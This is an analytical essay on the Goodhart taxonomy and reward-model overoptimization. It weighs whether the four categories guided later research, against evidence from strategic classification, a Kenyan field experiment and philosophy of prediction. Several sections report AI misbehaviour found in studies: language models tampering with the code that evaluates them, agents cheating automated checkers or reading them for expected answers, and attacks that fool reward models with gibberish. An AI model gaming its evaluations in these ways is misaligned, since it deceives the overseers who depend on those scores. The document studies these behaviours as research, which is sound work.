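Manheim and Garrabrant divided adversarial Goodhart in two. In adversarial misalignment, the agent selects some states over others because it knows what the regulator (their word for whoever optimizes the proxy) will select for afterward. In a cobra effect, the regulator rewards the agent for a high proxy score, and the agent raises the score in a way that does not serve the true goal. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that some people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones.

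Gao and colleagues wrote that adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy "actively manipulates the proxy". In their version, the adversary is the policy itself rather than an outside agent.

| Definition | Who acts | What that party wants |
|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant, 2017 | another agent | its own goal, opposed to V |
| Adversarial misalignment, 2018 | another agent that anticipates the selection | its own goal |
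| Cobra effect, 2018 | an agent that the regulator rewards for U | a high U as well as its own goal |
| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | the optimized policy | not specified |

The definitions cover different cases. A borrower who changes their phone habits to look creditworthy fits the 2017 definition and is a cobra effect, but does not fit the 2022 definition because nobody is training the borrower as a policy. A language model that tampers with its own tests fits the 2022 definition, but it fits the 2017 one only if the model has a separate goal, W, other than a high score. If training made tampering more frequent only because tampering earned rewards, the model has no such goal.

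*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category seems too broad to be very useful, and that its definition refers to agents while those of regressional and extremal Goodhart are statistical. The post later accepts the category but still calls it extremely broad and worth subdividing. It proposes, for example, to separate incentives that reward the wrong final outcome from incentives that mislead along the way. An example of the second kind is a tax rate that jumps from 10% to 15% of all income at some threshold, which gives people just below the threshold a reason not to earn more.

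Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had explicitly described adversarial Goodhart as less clear than the other modes and in need of further work. He added that all multi-agent failures are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If that is right, an adversary shows up in the data as noise, unfamiliar states or a broken causal link. "Adversarial" then refers to who caused the failure, which a curve of true scores cannot show.

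### What the Campbell's law model predicts

The 2018 paper does contain a small mathematical model of adversarial misalignment. Manheim and Garrabrant named it after Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. In the letters used here, the model is

U = V + X and M = W × X,

where M is a metric that the agent chooses after seeing the regulator's proxy. The agent keeps states with a high M, and the regulator then selects for a high U.

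M becomes useful to the agent once the regulator selects states with a high U. Without that selection, a high M could mean that W and X are both large and positive or that both are large and negative. But states with a high U usually have a positive X, and when X is positive, a high M means a high W.

Suppose that V, W and X are independent and normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Selecting on U does not affect W, so the correlation between W and M among the selected states is the average of X divided by the square root of the average of X². This gives the following values:

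| States selected by U | Correlation between W and M |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| Top half | 0.56 |
| Top 10% | 0.85 |
| Top 1% | 0.93 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.96 |

Manheim and Garrabrant report only that the correlation is zero at first and becomes positive after selection. They allow X to have any mean, but the correlation starts at zero only if the mean is zero. With a mean of 1, it is 0.71 before selection.

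The model therefore had a precise consequence that somebody could have checked against data, but neither of its creators' papers did. Manheim (2018) restated the model with slight changes in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, alongside several other toy models of multi-agent failure, but ran no experiment or simulation.

Testing the model would also have revealed little about overoptimization, because its agent does the regulator hardly any harm. Suppose that the agent keeps only the 10% of states with the highest M, and that the regulator then picks the top 1% of those by U. The average W is about 1.1 instead of 0, and the average V is about 2.0, compared with 1.9 if the agent had done nothing. The regulator loses only by having fewer states to choose from, since the same number of picks from the full set would have had an average V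 of about 2.4. The agent's selection also leaves V and X independent, so selecting for a high U cannot lower the average V below its starting level. The agent benefits from the regulator's optimization, but the model does not produce a curve like those of 2022.

This is because the 2018 model drops the conflict between W and V that the 2017 account assumed. Another of Manheim's models restores it by having the opponent want the exact opposite of what the victim wants. The opponent can also favor cases in which the victim's measurement is noisy. Suppose that half of all options have a V of 1 and the victim measures them exactly. The other half have a V of −1, and the opponent has arranged for the victim's measurements of them to have normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The average V is then 0 for a random option, 0.41 for best-of-3, 0.03 for best-of-8 and −0.97 for best-of-50.

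This curve rises, turns and ends far below its starting level, which independent noise cannot cause. But it would look the same if the bad options happened to be the hardest to measure, with no adversary involved. So even in a model with a real conflict, an observer cannot tell from the true score alone that there is an adversary. The observer would have to know what the adversary wanted, or see how the measurements changed once the adversary learned the proxy.

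### The warning that the scaling laws might break

Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their data, because their models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies." They thought it entirely plausible that later systems would be, and warned that adversarial Goodhart might then make their scaling laws break down, possibly through phase changes (abrupt departures from the measured trends). They advised caution in extrapolating from their results.

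This was sensible advice, but hardly a prediction. It did not specify how capable a policy must be before the formulas break, how large the break would be, or how to detect that a policy has begun to manipulate its proxy. If the formulas hold for a stronger model, one can always say that the model is still too weak, and if they fail, the cause could as easily be a different reward model or training method. The 2022 data could not have provided much warning either, since they covered only two policy sizes.

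In a break, a formula fitted to weak optimization or weaker policies would badly overestimate the true score of a stronger policy that has learned to manipulate its reward. Aouad and colleagues cite the taxonomy when they define overoptimization, but their scaling law has no term for an adversary.

### People who respond to a published rule

Computer scientists and economists have studied a nearby problem with much more precision. *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a Contestant, who knows the rule and can alter a person's features at some cost. Let x be the true features, Δ(x) the altered ones, h the correct decision, f the published rule and c the cost. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the two payoffs as

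Jury: P[h(x) = f(Δ(x))]

Contestant: E[f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))].

The Jury wants correct decisions. The Contestant wants acceptance, minus the cost of getting it.

For example, suppose that people with a true score above 60 deserve a loan, that the loan is worth 1 to each applicant, and that faking a point costs 0.1. Nobody will fake more than 10 points, so a pass mark of 60 would admit everybody with a true score above 50, while a pass mark of 70 would admit exactly the people who deserve a loan. As long as somebody knows the costs, the theory predicts in advance how many points people will fake and how far the pass mark must rise to correct for it.

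After the correction, an honest applicant with a true score of 65 has to fake 5 points or go without the loan. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), which links the problem to Goodhart's and Campbell's laws, calls this kind of harm to qualified people the social burden. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) counts changing a feature as real improvement if the feature causes the outcome, and as manipulation if it does not.

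Charles Goodhart himself has co-written a theory of this kind. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, consider a statistician who fits a linear model to honest data and publishes it. Future applicants then manipulate their data to raise their predicted outcome. If a feature has the coefficient b, and changing it by an amount a costs ca²/2, each applicant changes it by b/c. This raises the prediction by

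b²/c,

which they call the Goodhart bias. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.25, everyone moves the feature by 2 units, pays 0.5 for doing so and gains 1 point. Doubling the coefficient quadruples the bias, so statisticians who shrink their coefficients to avoid overfitting also reduce gaming, whether or not they intend to.

In this simple case, everyone gains the same amount, so the statistician can cancel the manipulation by subtracting 1 point from every prediction, though each applicant still bears its cost. The correlation between the proxy and the goal does not change, so there is no Goodhart effect under the 2018 definition, which requires that relationship to collapse. If the cost instead depends on the percentage change, people with larger true values inflate them by more, and the statistician has to reduce the model's slopes.

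Hennessy and Goodhart tested none of this on data. The best test of such a theory had already taken place in Kenya.

### A field experiment with predicted errors

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built a smartphone app that resembled Kenyan lending apps, which set credit limits according to how people use their phones. They recruited 1,557 people and registered their design in advance. The app used people's calls and texts to predict characteristics such as income, and paid them according to the prediction.

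The researchers first measured how hard each behavior was to game. In randomly assigned weeks, they paid participants to change a single behavior, for example 3 shillings for every text sent. People increased their outgoing texts far more readily than their calls. Gaming was also 2.5 times as easy for people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for those at the 10th. Unequal ability to game makes the proxy less informative, unlike the uniform gaming in Hennessy and Goodhart's simple case.

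From these costs, Björkegren and colleagues calculated how inaccurate an ordinary rule would become once participants could see it. They also designed a robust rule that gave less weight to behaviors that were easy to fake. The errors, averaged over income, intelligence and phone activity, were as follows:

| Average error | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Honest baseline data | $3.70 | $3.75 |
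| Predicted, rule disclosed | $4.34 | $3.85 |
| Measured, rule secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Measured, rule disclosed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

The theory correctly predicted that disclosure would make both rules worse and that the robust rule would worsen less. It was less accurate about the amounts. It underestimated both errors in the combined results and overestimated both for income alone, where it predicted an error of $4.66 for the ordinary rule and the measured error was $3.87. The income figures for disclosed rules come from only 91 and 74 person-weeks, so some of the discrepancy may be chance.

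The experiment also measured how much it helps to keep the proxy secret, as Garrabrant had recommended in 2017 for adversaries who are not superintelligent. Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. Participants who knew only that they should act like a high earner responded erratically and often in the wrong direction. They made fewer calls and sent more texts, although high earners do the opposite.

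This is the clearest case of someone predicting the size of an adversarial effect and then measuring it. It meets Garrabrant's definition, since participants wanted money while the researchers wanted accurate guesses, and it is a cobra effect because the researchers paid for the proxy. But the prediction was calculated from manipulation costs, and knowing that the effect was "adversarial" would not have helped with the calculation. These costs may be easier to obtain than the experiment suggests. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond, and the costs implied by their answers correlated at 0.75 with the measured costs.

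The experiment compared secret and disclosed rules but did not vary how hard anyone optimized, so it produced no curve in which to look for a turning point or a break in the scaling laws.

### Attacks on reward models

Work on attacking reward models is closer to the 2022 setting. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used the same kind of design, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 8-billion-parameter proxies. They trained a language model to write answers that one proxy would score high and a second very low. Under their strict criterion, an attack succeeded if the first proxy rated the answer above average and the gold model rated it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average.

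The attacks succeeded on all 128 test prompts. For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy against the proxy for three times as long as it took to reach its best true score. Its answers met the strict criterion on only 1.3% of the prompts, and many were good answers with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. In tests on three leading public reward models, with human judges and a looser criterion, the attacks succeeded 79% to 100% of the time, compared with 18% to 24% for overoptimized policies.

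A reward model can therefore have severe errors that ordinary optimization mostly fails to find. This supports the belief of Gao and colleagues that their curves did not capture adversarial effects, and suggests that the curves were a poor guide to what a determined adversary could do.

The attack resembles the 2017 definition quite closely. The second proxy stands in for true quality, so the attacker's goal W is roughly the reverse of V, and training ties W to a high U. But the researchers gave the attacker this goal, so the experiment shows how much damage such a goal could do, not whether a policy would acquire it. Bukharin and colleagues also did not fit the 2022 formulas or plot the attacker's true score against KL divergence.

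Training on successful attacks can improve a reward model. With real preference data, adding about 1,000 attack answers, labeled as bad, to the model's training data let policies improve for two to three times as many steps. In the synthetic setting, the best true score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a later or milder decline. After two rounds of this training, the attack no longer worked.

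In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker whose output reached the reward model in scrambled form, using only the reward model's scores as feedback. Their main target was ranked first on a public benchmark for reward models. It gave GPT-5's reference answers an average score of 17.5, and gave the attackers' gibberish an average of 33.6 in one version of the attack and 43.8 in another. In the second version, all 800 outputs outscored the reference answer to the same prompt.

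This experiment is more naturally labelled extremal Goodhart, because it used ordinary reinforcement learning in an unusual region of text. Although it is called an attack, it does not fit the 2017 definition, because the attacker had no goal except a high U. Unfamiliarity alone did not earn high scores, since random sequences averaged −3.4 and none beat its reference answer. The result does not contradict the earlier search by Kwa and colleagues, which looked for very high scores at a small KL divergence and found none. Zhang and colleagues put no penalty on divergence, so their attacker could move any distance from its starting point. They did not measure how the true score changed as it moved, so their results do not test the scaling laws.

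### Models that tamper with their own evaluation

The 2022 definition requires the policy itself to manipulate the proxy. Wu and Tang (2026) observed this under controlled conditions in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They trained two language models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, to solve programming problems. They gave the models access to the code that evaluated their solutions but did not prompt them to use it.

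Both models went through the same three phases in all five runs. For about the first 10 training steps, they often tried to tamper with the evaluation but mostly failed. From then until about step 25, they mostly attempted honest solutions, with limited success. After that, they began tampering again in ways that worked, and tampering soon dominated.

These models were between the two 2022 policies in size, so size alone did not keep the earlier policies from manipulating their proxy. The earlier policies also lacked the opportunity, because they could only write answers for a fixed reward model to score. Gao and colleagues may have meant more deliberate manipulation, since they cite a 2019 paper, co-written by Garrabrant, about trained systems that pursue their own goals.

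Wu and Tang found little sign of deliberate scheming. They looked for patterns in the models' internal activity that correspond to taking shortcuts, deceiving and being aware of an evaluation. When a tampering attempt was compared with a non-tampering one, the shortcut pattern was stronger in the tampering attempt 97% of the time (chance would give 50%). The other two patterns tracked tampering less consistently. These are correlations in two small models, but they fit better with a policy that drifts toward whatever earns a reward than with one that has a hidden goal W.

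The sudden return of tampering looks like the phase change Gao and colleagues had in mind. But Wu and Tang tracked the rate of tampering over training steps and did not compare a true score with the 2022 formulas, so they did not test whether the formulas fail.

The researchers tested their hypothesis that models return to tampering when honest solutions earn too little. With easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them honestly and never returned to tampering, while the 3-billion-parameter model, which solved fewer, still did. The fewer correct solutions the researchers allowed to influence each training step, the sooner both models returned to tampering. A formula that depends only on the policy's distance from its starting point leaves out this influence, so it would probably mispredict when the return happens.

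## How later researchers used the taxonomy

Researchers have measured or derived effects that resemble each of the four categories, often without mentioning the taxonomy. Whether the taxonomy helped them depends on what they knew and why they made their choices.

The argument that the taxonomy guided research has three premises:

1. The taxonomy came first.
2. The researchers knew it when they planned their work.
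3. It changed a choice they made, such as what to measure or what to assume.

The argument that researchers applied it afterwards also has three:

1. They obtained their results by other means.
2. They added the labels when they came to discuss those results.
3. The labels would have fitted other results too.

Both arguments can be right about the same paper, because a researcher might base an assumption on one category and later use another to label a curve that nobody had expected.

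### The premises and the 2022 experiment

The taxonomy came nearly five years before the 2022 data. OpenAI was studying Goodhart's law before the scaling-law paper appeared. In an April 2022 post, it recommended best-of-n sampling for empirical studies of the law because the method performs reliably and is easy to analyze mathematically. The law therefore probably influenced the choice of method, but OpenAI's reasons for using best-of-n apply whichever of the taxonomy's four mechanisms is at work.

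Gao and colleagues say they compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning because similarities between the methods might help to explain overoptimization in general, and differences might point to better algorithms. The categories could also have prompted the comparison, which resembles Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart, but Gao and colleagues don't give that as a reason.

The categories affected what the paper contains, but there is no sign that they changed what the researchers measured. Without the regressional category, the researchers might not have proved that ordinary noise cannot make the true score fall. They also listed "exploring adversarial Goodhart empirically" as future work, along with more practical items such as trying other environments and more policy sizes.

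The evidence favors the view that Gao and colleagues applied the taxonomy after they had their results. They found their formulas by trying out curves, and they introduce the taxonomy as a framework for discussing their results. Its place in the discussion section is weak evidence, because scientists usually put interpretation after results regardless of when they thought of it. Stronger evidence is that no step in choosing or checking the formulas required a category from the taxonomy.

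To test whether the labels would have fitted other results, one can imagine other curves:

| Behavior of the true score | Label that fits |
|---|---|
| Keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy | Regressional |
| Levels off | Regressional or causal |
| Rises, then falls smoothly (the actual result) | Extremal, from too crude a model |
| Falls abruptly | Extremal, from a change in regime, or adversarial |

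The taxonomy had a label for every outcome, so no curve could have counted against it as a whole. But the researchers could not have attributed the actual curve to ordinary noise alone. The third premise is therefore true of the set of labels, but not of regressional Goodhart as the researchers had expressed it in an equation.

Later researchers have also explained the same curves in other ways. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes overoptimization as the combined effect of policies exploiting a reward model's features and its internal representations. *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes the downturn to a dependence between error and true value. Either explanation could be true along with the extremal one, and the curves alone are not enough to determine which is most useful.

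### What the citations do

A citation shows that researchers knew of the taxonomy by the time they finished writing, but not that they used it. It therefore helps to sort citations by purpose: defining the subject, motivating it, interpreting results or setting an assumption.

Most of the 2025 and 2026 papers in this comparison came from full-text searches of arXiv, a preprint server, in early December 2026. The searches used the names of the four categories and of Manheim and Garrabrant. They were not exhaustive, so they show what kinds of use exist but not how common each is. The taxonomy is still a standard reference and appears, for example, in the reference lists of *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) and *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026).

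Several papers cite the taxonomy only to define or introduce Goodhart's law. Karwowski and colleagues mention it once, as one of the works that elaborate on the law. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), which studies models that learn to exploit loopholes in regulations, cites it alongside Goodhart for the popular wording of the law.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what a formal model would need to contain to test the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They list the taxonomy as related work but note that none of the works listed addresses their question. They distinguish a "weak" version of the hypothesis, which concerns only the limit of extreme optimization, from a "quantitative" version, which would estimate how much optimization it takes to cause harm. Kovarik and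 colleagues had to introduce this distinction themselves, although it also applies within each of the taxonomy's four categories and is the one that matters most for predicting overoptimization.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) names all four variants. It then says the wider literature shares the finding that the gap between proxy and goal widens with optimization pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends. This summary loses much of what the taxonomy was meant to distinguish, such as adversarial Goodhart's dependence on another agent's aims.

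Aouad and colleagues cite the taxonomy in their introduction to explain why overoptimization is a concern, and again when they define overoptimization. They contrast research on its mechanisms with their own aim of quantifying its effect on performance.

Majka and El-Mhamdi include the taxonomy among earlier attempts to formalize Goodhart's law. They credit it with a "set of case separation" but say it does not fully formalize the problem. Their own classes, such as benign and strong, describe outcomes rather than the causes in Garrabrant's categories. An experimenter who can measure true scores can look for these outcomes directly but would need more evidence to identify a cause.

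Papers that cite the taxonomy to interpret their results make the most use of its four labels. The 2022 paper is one example, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, by Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), is another. They built a detector for reward hacking and tested it on Terminal-Wrench, a collection of records of AI agents attempting command-line tasks, in which many agents cheated the automatic checker. They did not use the labels to train the detector. After presenting their results, they mapped the collection's types of exploit onto the taxonomy. They classified hollow implementations and faked outputs as extremal, reading the checker's code to find the expected answers as adversarial, and exploiting loopholes in the task's wording as causal.

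It is hard to show that these assignments are better than the alternatives. All four exploits pass the checker without accomplishing the task, so Garrabrant's definition of causal Goodhart arguably covers all of them. Belenky and colleagues also use nearly the same behavior to illustrate two different categories. Their extremal example is an agent that writes trivial tests to increase test coverage, and their causal example is a language model that writes passing tests without the effort that normally makes tests a sign of good code.

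These researchers also changed the definitions. They describe regressional Goodhart as a correlation that weakens under optimization pressure, and their example is an agent that is told to make code fast and makes it unmaintainable. In the 2017 account, a relationship that breaks down under strong optimization is extremal Goodhart. Their example of adversarial Goodhart is a model that training has made too agreeable. They treat the training signal as the adversary, but it is not an agent with its own goal. If researchers can change the definitions to suit their cases, it is even easier to make the labels fit any result.

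### A category that fixed an assumption

*Catastrophic Goodhart* provides the best evidence that the taxonomy guided later research. The paper grew out of a series of forum posts, one of which described its subject as the "Regressional Goodhart" case and referred readers to Garrabrant. The published version cites neither Garrabrant nor Manheim, and the category's name appears only in a reference to the "Regressional Goodhart Identity" from the 2022 paper.

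In the discussion of the posts, a reader objected to the word "catastrophic", since in the theorems the true value only returns to its starting level. Kwa and Thomas explained that they had not studied cases in which optimization makes things far worse because they wanted to study regressional Goodhart, which "naturally led us to the independence assumption". That assumption rules such cases out. They added that extremal Goodhart is probably more important overall, but that they were not trying to model it. Others, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, had already formalized the extremal case.

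This satisfies all three premises of the argument for guidance. The category existed, the researchers knew it, and they say it led them to an assumption that their main positive results depend on. It also helped them choose a problem that others had not covered.

Kwa and Thomas gave this explanation after the theorems, in reply to criticism, so it may be tidier than their original reasoning. In the same reply, they also gave the more practical reason that they could not think of a simple way to model dependent errors. Independence is the easiest assumption to work with, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang adopted it too, without relying on the category of regressional Goodhart. Kwa and Thomas might therefore have assumed independence even if nobody had named the category.

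Starting from a definite assumption was still useful because it showed where the theory stopped matching the data. Light-tailed, independent errors could not explain the 2022 downturn, so *Catastrophic Goodhart* proposed a new research direction. Developers might be able to build reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences, so that answers with undeservedly high scores would not also tend to be worse.

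### Results that did not need the categories

Results that researchers reached without the taxonomy are partial evidence of how much it contributed, since we can't observe which results would be missing if Garrabrant had never published it.

Karwowski and colleagues say that studying reward hacking through Goodhart's law gave them new insights, but they mean the law in general rather than the taxonomy. They took from it the familiar rise and fall of the true reward. To measure the fall, they scaled the true reward from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best and calculated how far it drops from its peak by the end of optimization. If it peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.6, the drop is 0.2. Neither this measure nor their geometric explanation depends on the taxonomy's four categories.

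Aouad and colleagues trace the result that true reward grows with the square root of KL divergence to Russo and Zou's 2016 analysis of selection bias, which predates the taxonomy. They also compare their model to the one in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which lists the taxonomy among its references but formalizes Goodhart's law with information theory. In that model, people can communicate only a limited number of bits about what they want. Unless that number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the resulting proxy will cause a catastrophe, and it would do better to ignore the proxy. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a few bits can produce better results than the status quo. Together, these results suggest that performance first improves and then collapses as capability grows.

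Economists and statisticians have older names for related effects, such as "winner's curse" and "optimizer's curse". *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a decision-maker uses an accurate, stable and calibrated model to choose a treatment. The model predicts a large benefit from the treatment it ranks best, but the actual benefit is zero. This happens because optimization moves the decision into a region with little data, where the model is much less accurate. That sounds like extremal Goodhart, although both names suggest regressional Goodhart. The paper's analysis does not depend on which category applies.

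Authors who need a theorem for their argument also tend to use work based on tails and outcomes. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimize general-purpose AI, because they cannot locate in advance the point at which further optimization becomes harmful. Their central step relies on results from El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, particularly the "strong" form of Goodhart's law. The claim that developers cannot locate that point is too strong for simple cases, such as best-of-n with roughly normal scores, where a researcher can estimate it beforehand, but it is more plausible for general-purpose systems.

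The main quantitative results would therefore probably exist without the taxonomy. The taxonomy was more likely needed for the 2022 paper's interpretation of its coefficients, and perhaps for the explicit use of ordinary noise as a null hypothesis. However, a missing citation does not prove that the taxonomy had no influence, because authors may pick up a distinction from colleagues or forum posts without citing its source, as the published version of Kwa and Thomas's work shows.

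### Directing attention without predicting numbers

A defender of the taxonomy could accept all this and reply that it never had to predict numbers. A list of possible causes of a fever helps a doctor decide which tests to order, even though it does not predict the patient's temperature. The four categories could similarly help researchers decide what to study and how to divide the work. As a small example, Kwa and Thomas left the extremal case to others. Belenky and colleagues make the related claim that each variant implies a different way to prevent the failure, but they do not say which remedy goes with which variant.

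The defence is reasonable, but it can also be checked against evidence. Documents that researchers wrote before they had results, such as proposals or preregistered plans, would support it directly if they gave a category as the reason for running one experiment rather than another. They would be better evidence than recollections or citations in finished papers.

A list of causes is also of little use for dividing work unless people apply it the same way. Belenky and colleagues suggest labelling every hacking record in Terminal-Wrench with its Goodhart variant and the checker flaw that made the hack possible. If two people labelled the records separately, their agreement would show how well defined the categories are. With four equally common labels, two people guessing at random would agree on 25% of the records. If the annotators did little better than that, developers could hardly use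 the labels to choose which remedy to try.

So far, the history of causal Goodhart counts against the defence that the taxonomy directs researchers' attention well. If it did, it should have led somebody to run Garrabrant's test, but the researchers who came closest to doing so do not cite the taxonomy.

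## What predictive use of the taxonomy would have required

Hitchcock and Sober illustrate their argument from overfitting with two imaginary scientists who have the same data. Penny proposes a theory after seeing only part of the data, and it accurately predicts the rest. Annie sees all the data before proposing hers. If we don't know what the theories are or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is a reason to trust her theory more than Annie's, because an overfitted theory would probably have failed on the data she hadn't yet seen.

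To account for a theory's adjustable parameters, Hitchcock and Sober rely on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who estimated how well a model with k such parameters will predict new data as

log(probability of the known data under the best-fitting version) − k.

By this standard, adding a third coefficient to one of the 2022 formulas would be worthwhile only if it made the data more than e (about 2.7) times as likely.

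One objection, quoted from Jarrett Leplin in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a theorist's knowledge and intentions seem to have no bearing on how well supported the theory is. Hitchcock and Sober can accept much of this. They agree that if we can inspect both theories and compute their scores, it makes no difference who saw which data first. The flexibility of each theory is then what matters.

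A researcher who explains a curve with the Goodhart taxonomy can choose among four categories, several subtypes and any mixture of them. It is unclear how many parameters this amounts to, whereas the 2022 best-of-n formula has two coefficients. Without a parameter count, nobody can calculate how much to penalize the explanation for its flexibility, so predictions made in advance are the best available check.

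The philosopher John Worrall makes a related point about adjustable parameters. Physicists can calculate the wavelength of light from the bright and dark fringes it produces after passing through two slits, but the fringes support the calculated wavelength only if there is independent evidence that light is a wave. Similarly, fitting the 2022 curves gave a value of β for each reward model but no evidence that β measures extremal Goodhart.

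### What Mendeleev's table had

A classification can yield numerical predictions. In 1869, Dmitri Mendeleev published a periodic table that arranged the known elements by atomic weight and grouped those with similar chemistry. He left gaps for undiscovered elements, including one with an atomic weight of 45. Ten years later, chemists discovered scandium, with a weight of 44.6.

Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, describe the rule that Mendeleev gave for such estimates, which was to average an element's four neighbors. He illustrated it with selenium, whose weight was already known to be about 79. Its neighbors are sulfur (32), tellurium (127.5), arsenic (75) and bromine (80), and

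(32 + 127.5 + 75 + 80) / 4 = 78.6.

Mendeleev had an ordering variable that chemists could measure independently of the table, and a rule for calculating a number from an element's position. The Goodhart taxonomy has no ordering variable and no such rule. Gao and colleagues had both, since d orders the policies and their formulas give a true score for each value of d.

Mendeleev did not always follow his rule. It gives gallium an atomic weight of 70.9, but he published a figure two or three units lower without explaining why. Because the rule was explicit, later readers could see that he had departed from it. The ordering could also conflict with the evidence. It required tellurium to be lighter than iodine, but tellurium is heavier. Chemists later found that the right ordering variable was atomic number.

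Philosophers often cite Mendeleev to show that scientists value prediction more than accommodation. Scerri and Worrall dispute this, partly because 132 of the 197 journal articles that mentioned the periodic law between 1871 and 1890 omitted its confirmed predictions of new elements. Akeroyd (2010), in *The philosophical significance of Mendeleev’s successful predictions*, adds that the discoverers of gallium and scandium had anticipated these elements from triads, an older grouping of similar elements in threes. A prediction that follows from both triads and the periodic law does not favor either.

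### Requirements for the Goodhart categories

The comparison suggests that researchers would have needed five things to make predictions with the taxonomy:

1. A rule for assigning a case to a category before anyone knows the outcome.
2. A measure of optimization pressure that is comparable across methods.
3. A consequence of each category that the other categories do not share.
4. A way to separate effects that occur together.
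5. A result that would show that an assignment was wrong.

### Whether people assign cases the same way

The forum post *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* describes an attempt to apply the categories to people who treat agreement as a sign of good reasoning. In one case, somebody gains power and notices that others agree with them more. The author first labelled this adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again, and asked whether anyone wanted to argue for extremal.

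To tell two of the categories apart, a commenter suggested that a regressional proxy stops working as soon as somebody optimizes it, while an extremal proxy works until its values become very high. The commenter's regressional example was an empty email inbox, which usually shows that its owner has dealt with their messages, but not if a filter deletes them all. Under Garrabrant's sampling test, the inbox example is causal Goodhart. The commenter's rule also contradicts the 2017 account, in which a regressional proxy remains useful under optimization.

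Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law*, offer a better rule. They follow an objective from the designer's wishes to the running program, and choose the category according to where it goes wrong:

- If the chosen type of reward function cannot express the wishes exactly, the effect is regressional.
- If the designer writes a worse reward function than that type allows, the effect is extremal. For example, an agent in a boat race may go in circles to hit the same reward blocks repeatedly.
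- If the agent exploits a flaw in the running code, for example by changing its own reward function, the effect is causal.

A designer could apply much of this rule before training. However, Krakovna and Kumar were unsure where regressional effects end and extremal ones begin, because a poorly chosen type of reward function can also cause extremal effects. They also could not place adversarial Goodhart at any one step, since an adversary can exploit errors at all of them.

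Krakovna and Kumar's labels also conflict with other people's. They call tampering with the reward causal Goodhart, but it fits the 2022 definition of adversarial Goodhart. In their diagram of causal Goodhart, the agent affects the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. Mateusz, in *goodhart typology via structure function and randomness*, uses a nearly identical diagram for regressional Goodhart, in which an intervention affects the measure directly as well as through the goal.

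These few cases cannot show how often people disagree, especially since some of the writers discussed them because they were difficult. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* proposed a broader test, which was to sort existing lists of examples into the taxonomy. As with the Terminal-Wrench records, two people could label the cases separately. If they agreed on 70% of them, compared with 25% by guessing, their agreement corrected for chance would be

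(0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.6,

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. To test prediction, the descriptions would have to leave out how each system failed.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest a starting point for a more measurable rule by relating the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Researchers could therefore check whether a policy's answers fall within the range of the reward model's training data, and decide beforehand how far outside that range counts as extremal.

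### Comparing optimization across methods

Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much optimization power is applied, but they did not propose a unit for it. KL divergence is the usual measure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* applies it to training, best-of-n and changes to a model's prompt, and explains why it cannot rank their risks. A small KL divergence may make an exploit much more common if the starting policy already produces it occasionally, while a large one may lead to answers that the proxy scores accurately.

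Prompts show the problem especially clearly because a one-line instruction can change behavior more than a long one. In one production system, revising the prompt to use an AI judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate on one of the judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

Researchers could instead compare answers with the same prompt and proxy score, as suggested for causal Goodhart, but this would not show which method is likely to go further.

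### An experiment with known flaws

A shared scale would not be enough, because different flaws can produce the same curve. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a flawed proxy as

U = aV + (1 − a)S,

where a is between 0 and 1 and S is a feature that the proxy rewards but that does not make an answer acceptable. Because the best policy under a KL penalty only reweights answers by their proxy scores, light optimization lowers the true score if

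a × Var(V) + (1 − a) × Cov(V, S)

is negative. S could be noise, answer length or an adversary's advertising, and the condition would be the same. Naming a category therefore changes the forecast only if it adds something about how S is related to V, or about how that relationship changes under optimization.

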